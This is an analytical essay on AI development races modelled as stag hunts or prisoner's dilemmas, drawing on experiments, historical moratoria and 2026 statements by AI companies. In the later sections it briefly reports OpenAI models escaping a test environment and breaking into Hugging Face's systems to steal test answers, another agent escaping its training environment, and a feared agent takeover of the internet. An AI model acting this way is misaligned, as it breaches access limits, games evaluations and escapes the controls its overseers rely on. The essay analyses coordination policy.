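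Against a rival who is always careful, a player whose plan begins recklessly makes one reckless move and then copies the rival's caution. That player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a single reckless move carries an average risk of only about 12 per cent, so the player expects about 97 points instead of 59. Unconditional caution is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. This reverses the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the option of being slightly more careful eliminated a reckless equilibrium.

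Mutual caution can survive if the players retaliate. If each player copies the other's last move, but one begins recklessly and the other carefully, they take turns being reckless. The player who began recklessly is reckless only about half the time and often ties instead of winning. That player's expected payoff is about 47 points when the maximum risk is 90 per cent and about 62 when it is 60 per cent. Two players who both begin carefully get 59 each, so retaliation is enough to deter a reckless start at 90 per cent but not quite enough at 60.

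Mutual recklessness has a different weakness. A player who starts carefully and then copies an always-reckless opponent stays half a step behind until the end, losing the prize but earning 16.6 points without any risk. Deliberately losing this way is better than being reckless too, which has an expected payoff of only 6.8 points when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

With all four plans available, Fernández Domingos and Han find only reckless equilibria when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, and only conditional caution when it is 90 per cent. Their payoffs imply that both kinds of outcome are stable only between about 65 and 76 per cent. Because 60 and 90 per cent are both outside this narrower range, it can't explain why people behaved alike at these two levels if they were using conditional plans. The analysis predicts that they would have behaved in nearly opposite ways.

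### Plans that spread by imitation

The experiment grew out of a series of models in which successful plans spread through a population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models 100 players who race each other in pairs. Sometimes one player compares its average payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other's plan if it has done better. Occasionally a player tries a plan at random. The model calculates how common each plan is in the long run.

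A careful player needs a fixed number of rounds to finish, and a reckless player is s times as fast. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing early is valuable even without a rival to beat. A player who is always reckless loses everything with probability r. In a short race the prize matters far more than the returns earned on the way, and with those returns left out the payoffs are proportional to:

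| Own plan | Rival always careful | Rival always reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Always careful** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always reckless** | s(1−r) | s(1−r)/2 |

Han and colleagues derive two boundaries from these payoffs. Two careful players do better than two reckless ones when r is above 1 − 1/s, and caution is risk-dominant when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). They call the range between the boundaries the "dilemma zone", because players would be better off careful but imitation makes them reckless.

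The payoffs also imply a third boundary. Caution is a best response to a careful rival only when r is above 1 − 1/(2s), whereas recklessness is always a best response to a reckless rival, because a careful player gets nothing against one. If reckless players are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries fall as follows:

| Risk of a setback (r) | Game | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Reckless, and better for the players |
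| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Reckless |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Mostly reckless |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Mostly careful |

The model therefore has two stable states when the risk is above 67 per cent, except when a setback is almost certain, where small returns along the way make recklessness unstable. Han and colleagues recommend regulation for the whole dilemma zone, although assurance might be enough in the part that is a stag hunt.

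In a long race, the returns along the way matter more than the prize. If nobody detects recklessness, always being careful and always being reckless are both stable when the risk is between about 58 and 70 per cent. Players who copy their rivals make caution more common, because recklessness is less profitable once the rival responds. At low risks, this can make players more careful than is good for them. Han and colleagues suggest that governments should then encourage risk-taking, but this advice is based only on the players' own gains and losses.

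More competitors make short races more dangerous. The dilemma zone grows and the range in which caution prevails disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless player who wins. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that recklessness is much less common when a few players have many rivals and most have only a few than when everyone has the same number. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole population through a well-chosen minority. However, their simulations use at least 100 players, and the number of rivals can vary less in a race among a handful of leading labs.

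The version with four plans fits the experiment poorly if we assume that players reliably copy whatever works best. According to Pham and colleagues, at maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent, it then predicts reckless moves about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the rates were 64, 56 and 56 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by assuming that success has little influence on imitation and that players often experiment. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees a plan earning 50 points more than their own copies it only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one that earns the same. With that much randomness, the fit is weak evidence that people were following the four plans.

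The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), notes that believing there is a race can be enough to create one, which applies to all these models. The experiment could not test this, because the instructions told everyone that they were in a race.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made reckless moves 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Three Gemini models made them between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. People made them 56 per cent of the time.

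The models also responded differently to the risk of a setback. The table shows the share of reckless moves for the five models with published figures at each level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
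| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, including between 60 and 90 per cent, where people did not. GPT-5-nano was usually careful even at 10 per cent, where recklessness has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

Claude Opus 5 was reckless in nearly every move when the risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. It was reckless in 33 per cent of moves overall, which suggests that it was also nearly always careful at 60 per cent risk. If so, it came close to the payoff-dominant outcome at all three levels, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones at 10 per cent, and two careful players do much better at 60 and 90. But Claude was playing against a copy of itself, which is easier to coordinate with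 than a stranger, so these results are weak evidence of how it would play against a different model or a person.

People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among people, while three accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the rival's previous move hardly helped to predict what it did next. For people, that move was by far the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in this respect, although it was reckless less than half as often as they were.

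Instructions could greatly change the models' behaviour. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of reckless moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. A company that used such a model to help plan strategy could therefore get cautious or reckless advice, depending on how it described itself.

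Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made reckless moves 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model became steadily more reckless with more players, but the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, the model's share of reckless moves ranged from zero to about a third. Larger models may well do better, but without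 the same test it is hard to know whether their moves are strategic.

### A danger that only the winner faces

In both experiments, a reckless player's setback did not harm its rival. Apart from the small payments in each round, the experiments match the worked example when a reckless player is certain to beat a careful one and a setback does no damage beyond the loss of the prize. Mutual caution and mutual recklessness are still both equilibria because a careful player can't win against a reckless one, so being careful protects no chance of winning the prize.

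When the danger is private, players can also avoid it by losing, which is why conditional caution does so well at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. Losing would not protect them from a shared catastrophe. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, and two tied players faced a single setback together, staying careful against a reckless rival would be worth 5.4(1−r). Being reckless too would be worth 68(1−r), which is more at any risk below 100 per cent. With the two simple plans, mutual recklessness would therefore be stable at all those risks, instead of only up to 92 per cent.

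Han and colleagues report that sharing the setback between rivals doesn't change their results for short races. This offers limited reassurance, because the loser of a short race has little to lose in their model. The result would change if a catastrophe also destroyed what the players had before the race.

Suppose a shared setback took an extra 504 points from each player, about five times the prize. Even at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player who was always reckless could then expect no more than 59 points against a careful rival, the same as if they were careful. Any larger loss would turn the experiment's deadlock into a stag hunt between the two simple plans. Neither experiment included such losses, so neither shows whether people or language models become more careful when a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

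## What rivals have said and done

A race in progress could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a player does when it knows its rival is being careful. Players rarely know this outside laboratory experiments. The nuclear powers created such a situation in 1958, biologists did so in 1974, and AI companies spent much of 2026 discussing whether to do the same.

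### The pause on gene splicing

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria, and many laboratories could soon do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

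In July 1974 Berg, Boyer, Cohen and eight other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Researchers everywhere seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace most of the pause with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

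The scientists who stopped first were among those with the most to gain from continuing, so others had little reason to fear that the leaders would use the pause to get further ahead. Researchers were competing mainly for scientific credit, which they earn by publishing their work, so breaking the pause in secret would have brought little reward. The pause delayed their work by months rather than years. Many also feared that an accident would lead to harsh laws that would hurt the whole field.

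All of this made recklessness unattractive while others were careful, so the pause doesn't look like a prisoner's dilemma. It could have been a stag hunt or Harmony. Those games differ in what a careful player does once a rival turns reckless, and no major laboratory turned reckless.

Researchers became slightly less disciplined as the potential rewards grew. In early 1977, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to clone the rat insulin gene, and companies were becoming interested in insulin. The San Francisco researchers used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They said they later destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified material.

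### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing but might resume if the United States and Britain continued. Both kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. By then President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. All three countries hurried to finish tests before that date, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after it. None of the three then tested for almost three years.

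No treaty required the countries to keep this moratorium. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that his country would not test unless the Western powers did. American officials worried that the Soviets might be secretly testing underground, where a small explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake.

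The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The United States and Britain had not tested during the moratorium, but France, which had never joined, had tested four times. The Soviets had prepared in secret, and they set off more than 50 explosions in about two months. The United States tested underground within two weeks but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

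Khrushchev's 1960 promise was what a player in a stag hunt would say, but he broke it while his main rivals were keeping theirs. That suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which a long lead in testing was worth more than continued restraint. The shared damage was also modest, because although fallout harmed people everywhere, one more series of tests threatened neither country's survival.

The Soviet return to nuclear testing could still fit a stag hunt in two ways. The Berlin crisis may have changed the payoffs by raising the value of new weapons, or Soviet leaders may have counted France's tests as Western tests. Soviet insiders disagreed about the payoffs: the physicist Andrei Sakharov warned Khrushchev in July 1961 that new tests would mostly help the United States. Under either explanation, nearly three years of mutual caution didn't prove that caution was stable.

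### Written permission to relax

AI companies have published some of their best responses to rivals in their safety frameworks. These policies set out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, and several include provisions for cases where rivals take less care. The companies revise the frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Framework | What happens if rivals take less care |
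|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 (October 2024) | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the danger. It would admit the overall risk and press for regulation. |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 2 (February 2025) | Google DeepMind's use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
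| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a danger that rivals' models already pose counts for less. |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. |
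| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and ties its commitment to delay a dangerous model to having a significant lead. |

Under the OpenAI clause and the older Anthropic one, read as strategies, each company would be cautious when its rivals are careful and less cautious when they are reckless, as a player in a stag hunt would be. Caution is a strategic complement in the worked example for the same reason Anthropic gave.

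These clauses are weak evidence, though. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could publish the same words as a threat to retaliate, or as an excuse prepared in advance. One reckless developer is also enough to trigger the OpenAI and older Anthropic clauses, and the same feature made large groups do badly in the effort experiments.

In version 3 of Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the commitment to delay depends on Anthropic's own position in the race, much as the front-runner's restraint does in Roussel and colleagues' model. Such a commitment lapses when the race gets close.

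Each company also judges whether its own policy applies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had.

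### From a petition to proposed limits

On 28 July 2026, just after the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the first joint statement of the year. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Nolan, they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

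Signing the statement did not commit anyone to being careful, even if everyone else was careful. The statement may still have mattered, because it publicly showed each company that people at the others were worried too. A first-day copy of the list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies. Although Meta's chief scientist had signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the calls for a slowdown and expressed surprise that the discussion was "so filled with doom".

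Zuckerberg's disagreement matters beyond the one missing signature. If he thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than the others do, Meta may prefer to race even when its rivals are careful.

In early September several people at the companies went further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui also noted that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so slowing down may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

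The next day, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what badly aligned agents might do once they were more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

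His plan had three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the companies kept their safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other people. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so it is an agreement to go slowly.

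The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea to different degrees. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His promise was to match Anthropic's openness, and it did not commit either company to a slower pace. He also thought that companies could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law.

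ABC News also quoted Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, the advantage of speed is small, so less damage is needed to make mutual caution stable. A rival that believes a few months will decide the race has no reason to accept his argument.

The proposals became more specific in November. On the 22nd Pachocki published figures showing how well OpenAI's models predict text, a measure known as *perplexity* or pretraining loss, and suggested basing shared limits on this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures let competitors see where OpenAI stands. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

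Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post proposing agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. They did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In the same post, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

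They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Taken literally, this is a promise to be careful whatever rivals do, as in Harmony. Amodei (2026) made a similar promise in his second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. These commitments would conflict if Anthropic concluded that AI could not be built safely and an authoritarian state went ahead anyway. Anthropic's choice in that case would show whether its preferences fit Harmony or a stag hunt.

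Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to collaborate on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss. One is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a lab could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

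By December the two companies had matched each other twice, once on evaluators and once on publishing their figures. Players behave this way when openness is a strategic complement, meaning that one player's openness gives the other more reason to be open. Neither exchange committed either company to slowing down.

### What the companies did meanwhile

Kaplan's figures also showed how fast Anthropic was still moving. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that they include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's figures also included an unreleased model from November.

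On 21 September, nine days after Altman backed Amodei's call, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The first main goal it lists is to build an automated AI researcher. OpenAI wanted this system to work on alignment, with people staying involved in the process. Even so, the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was AI that improves AI.

After four months of public agreement, the companies were still racing. This doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere, because players stuck in the reckless equilibrium of a stag hunt would also keep racing while calling for a joint slowdown.

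Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had lost patience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, blamed the companies' choices. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed the company was trying its best. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had signed the July petition, saw a problem that companies can only solve together. He told readers that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios.

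Outside critics looked at who would gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A leading company might want a slowdown to protect its lead, even if it did not fear catastrophe. This motive explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's, since OpenAI supported the same call while Anthropic was, in Karpf's words, "beating OpenAI at its own game".

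Another criticism concerns what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic competes at the frontier and rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. In the models' terms, speed and safety practices are both strategic complements, so a company that leads on both gives its rivals reason to speed up and reason to improve their safety practices. The net effect depends on which response is stronger.

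Lobbying is further evidence of what companies want. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that would be cautious if it were sure its rivals would be too should welcome audits of everyone. It might still oppose a particular state's version, for example because the rules would bind only some of its rivals.

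### Washington and Beijing

The US government mostly treated a slowdown as a danger. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Bessent first states a belief about the rival and then a best response to it, which fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. His second comment, on how bad losing would be, is relevant only to how much trust the United States would need.

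In the LessWrong model, both sides can stop. If doom is worth -100, winning is worth 5 and the chance of doom is 10 per cent, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses, so the race is a stag hunt. If losing is worth -10, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 55 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is as bad as doom, it needs to be 90 per cent sure. An official who fears losing that much could say what Bessent said and still prefer a mutual pause to any race.

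Washington held its own companies back, though not as part of a bargain with rivals. Nolan reported that US export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks in 2026, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found the administration torn between its public opposition to regulation and a private view that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. According to Amodei, the White House has since supported outside evaluators inside AI companies and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

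China's commerce ministry publicly attacked Amodei's September essay, in which he called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) summarized the ministry's reply in the title *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

This doesn't show that China prefers racing to mutual caution, because Amodei was proposing to slow both sides while keeping China behind, and a country could reject that offer in any of the five games. China's response to an offer of equal restraint would have revealed more about its preferences.

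### What leaders believe about the danger

Whether the race is a stag hunt depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, which some of the people in it have estimated. Hubinger thinks the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade is greater than 10 per cent. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and Musk has given figures of 10 to 20 per cent. Hassabis has called the risk real but declined to put a number on it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent.

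With a speed advantage of 0.9, these probabilities imply the following thresholds in the worked example:

| Probability of catastrophe | Damage ratio at which mutual caution becomes stable | Damage ratio at which caution becomes risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Anyone who accepts one of the higher figures, and thinks extinction is much worse than winning is good, should regard the race as a stag hunt in which caution is the safer choice. But the stated probabilities don't measure quite the same thing as p, which covers only reckless development. A leader's overall estimate averages over both careful and reckless development, and over every company that might do it.

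In his second essay, Amodei says he believes the right choices can make the risks of building AI very small, and he rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed. That view gives a company a strong reason to be careful. It also gives a company that trusts its own methods more than its rivals' a reason to finish first, as in the model of pre-emption.

Evidence of beliefs about rivals is harder to find than evidence of beliefs about risk. What we know of officials' and executives' expectations about the other side comes mostly from remarks like Bessent's, which they make in public and for a purpose, rather than from surveys. Signers of the July petition wrote of "intense competitive pressure" that keeps any single lab from slowing down, Axios reported. They evidently expected rivals to carry on if one lab held back, but that doesn't show what they thought rivals would do under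 a joint slowdown. A critical belief concerns that expectation, so the most important number in the theory has the least evidence behind it.

### "We would slow if they did"

Most of the companies' statements in 2026 amount to this sentence. It describes the best response in a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say it too, because that player also gains when its rival slows. Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies here, and Khrushchev's promise is a historical example.

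The companies' requests also don't show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation with speed limits, which would fit a prisoner's dilemma because cooperation there requires enforcement. Companies in a stag hunt might also want such a law if they feared that one rival, perhaps one less worried about catastrophe, would never slow down voluntarily.

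A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its statements, and the companies can point to a few. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure about the model's safety and partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began while Claude was still unreleased. This shows that Anthropic was willing to accept a delay for the sake of caution when it saw no race to lose. It doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to a careful rival, since Anthropic had not announced that it was waiting.

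In Amodei's other, more successful example from that talk, Anthropic published its scaling policy first, and the other companies followed within months. But publishing a policy sets a company back much less than a six-month delay, especially if the policy lets the company relax when its rivals do.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. It later wrote that this had come "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. The pause was the closest thing to a real test of whether rivals were only waiting for someone else to slow down. Anthropic nonetheless had a new internal model that month and a much stronger one in November.

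That is some evidence against the stag hunt, though weaker than it may seem. Models take time to train, so Anthropic may have been committed to its September model before OpenAI paused. OpenAI was also responding to an accident and had not offered to stay paused if others joined it, so its rivals had little reason to follow. In a clearer test, one company would announce in advance how long it would hold back and what it wanted in return, then wait long enough for the others to respond.

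## What could move rivals to the careful outcome

Rivals stuck in the reckless equilibrium of a stag hunt already prefer mutual caution and lack only confidence that the others will be careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence doesn't help unless the payoffs change. Some measures increase confidence, some change the payoffs, and a few do both.

The table applies several measures to the worked example. Each percentage is a critical belief, which is how confident a player must be in its rival's caution to be careful itself. In the last row, it is how confident the first player must be that its rival will follow.

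| Change to the worked example | Damage equal to the prize | Damage twice the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | Caution never pays | 65% |
| The speed advantage falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 33% | Caution always pays |
| Both players raise their estimate of the catastrophe probability from 0.2 to 0.3 | 61% | 32% |
| Whoever causes a catastrophe also pays a sum equal to the prize | 56% | 33% |
| The loser of a safe race gets a quarter of the prize | 52% | 26% |
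| Each player has an 80% chance of catching a reckless rival in time to respond | 19% | 11% |
| One player visibly commits itself to caution first | The rival has no reason to follow | 34% |

Caution becomes risk-dominant at a damage ratio of 2.6, but cutting the speed advantage to 0.7 lowers that threshold to 0.8. Raising the shared estimate of the catastrophe probability to 0.3 instead lowers it to about 1.27.

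### Making recklessness less profitable

Rivals can reduce the speed advantage of skipping precautions by making the precautions faster. *Against racing to AGI* lists work they could share without agreeing on a pace, including safety techniques, defences against misuse and infrastructure for AI agents. But techniques that make a system easier to control also make it more useful, which may make the race more valuable to win. A law could also require every developer to test for a minimum time, so that nobody gains by skipping the tests, but it would bind only developers in its jurisdiction.

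A higher estimate of the danger helps only if both rivals accept it, because a rival that still thinks the danger is small may race even if the other is careful.

Liability makes the player that deploys an unsafe system pay more than the player that doesn't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how much more. In the earlier example from that paper, the damage is 500, deployment costs 10 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A player would rather lead than follow whenever the prize is above 12.5. But if we count both players' losses, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize is above 262.5. A liability of 1,000, twice the damage, raises the player's threshold from 12.5 to 262.5.

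A smaller liability can stop a particular race. With a prize of 100, leading is worth 70 more than following, so a 20 per cent chance of paying 350 cancels the advantage. If the liability is above 350, waiting is the best response whether the rival deploys or waits. The game is then Harmony instead of a stag hunt, and the careful outcome no longer depends on trust.

Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so the paper proposes that developers put up the money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, whether or not a disaster followed.

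This arrangement is stronger than the paper's formula suggests. Under the formula, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If the developer is certain to forfeit its deposit, a deposit of 200 has the same effect as a liability of 1,000. Even so, no company could deposit a fifth of the cost of a global catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that full liability is impossible for the worst disasters and recommends partial liability instead. But a developer that expects to dominate the world might be willing to lose the deposit. A government that builds the system itself is even harder to hold liable, because no court has authority over it.

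Sharing the prize reduces the reward for coming first. With the same numbers, the paper's formula gives the follower about 48 per cent of the prize, and raising the damage from 500 to 5,000 increases this only to just under 50 per cent. The paper recommends adjusting the share to the danger, but for any serious danger the split is close to equal. The follower's share is so large because the damage cancels out in this model, so almost any advantage from leading would cause a race. In the worked example, where a careful winner prevents the catastrophe, giving the loser a quarter of the prize is enough to make caution risk-dominant at a damage ratio of about 1.05.

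Under a *windfall clause*, developers promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues examine whether firms would want to sign one. Suppose the leading firm would otherwise run a 50 per cent risk of disaster to stay ahead, and considers seeing the money go to good causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. If every firm pledges 62.5 per cent of its windfall, the leader does best by taking every precaution. The clause raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, on a scale where a disaster is worth 0 and keeping the whole prize is worth 1.

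Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safe. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. The main doubt is whether the winner would pay. A firm rich enough to trigger the clause might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, and the incentive to be careful depends on everyone believing that it won't do so.

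Reducing the damage from a catastrophe can make caution harder to sustain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of the race. In the worked example, lowering the damage from five times the prize to one times the prize would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't justify leaving people unprotected, and preparing to counter rivals' weapons should make caution easier, because a country that can defend itself against a rival's AI has less to lose by coming second.

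### Checking what rivals are doing

Monitoring lets a careful player respond before a reckless rival has won. When the damage equals the prize, a player that turns reckless against a careful rival gets 54 instead of 50, but only 20 if the rival notices in time and turns reckless too. A 12 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough to make turning reckless worse on average than staying careful, which changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Better monitoring then lowers how confident each player must be that its rival will be careful, because a careful player is less likely to face a reckless rival unprepared.

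Detecting cheating in time is the difficult part, because only the company itself knows about a new model before deployment, and a long delay can hide cheating until it has succeeded.

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. According to *Against racing to AGI*, developing frontier AI may continue to require large clusters of computers, which are relatively easy to monitor because of their physical size. Improvements in algorithms are harder to see, and they could let developers build dangerous systems with less hardware, so counting computers may become less informative. Inspections can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement, and researchers are still working on ways to confirm compliance without exposing them.

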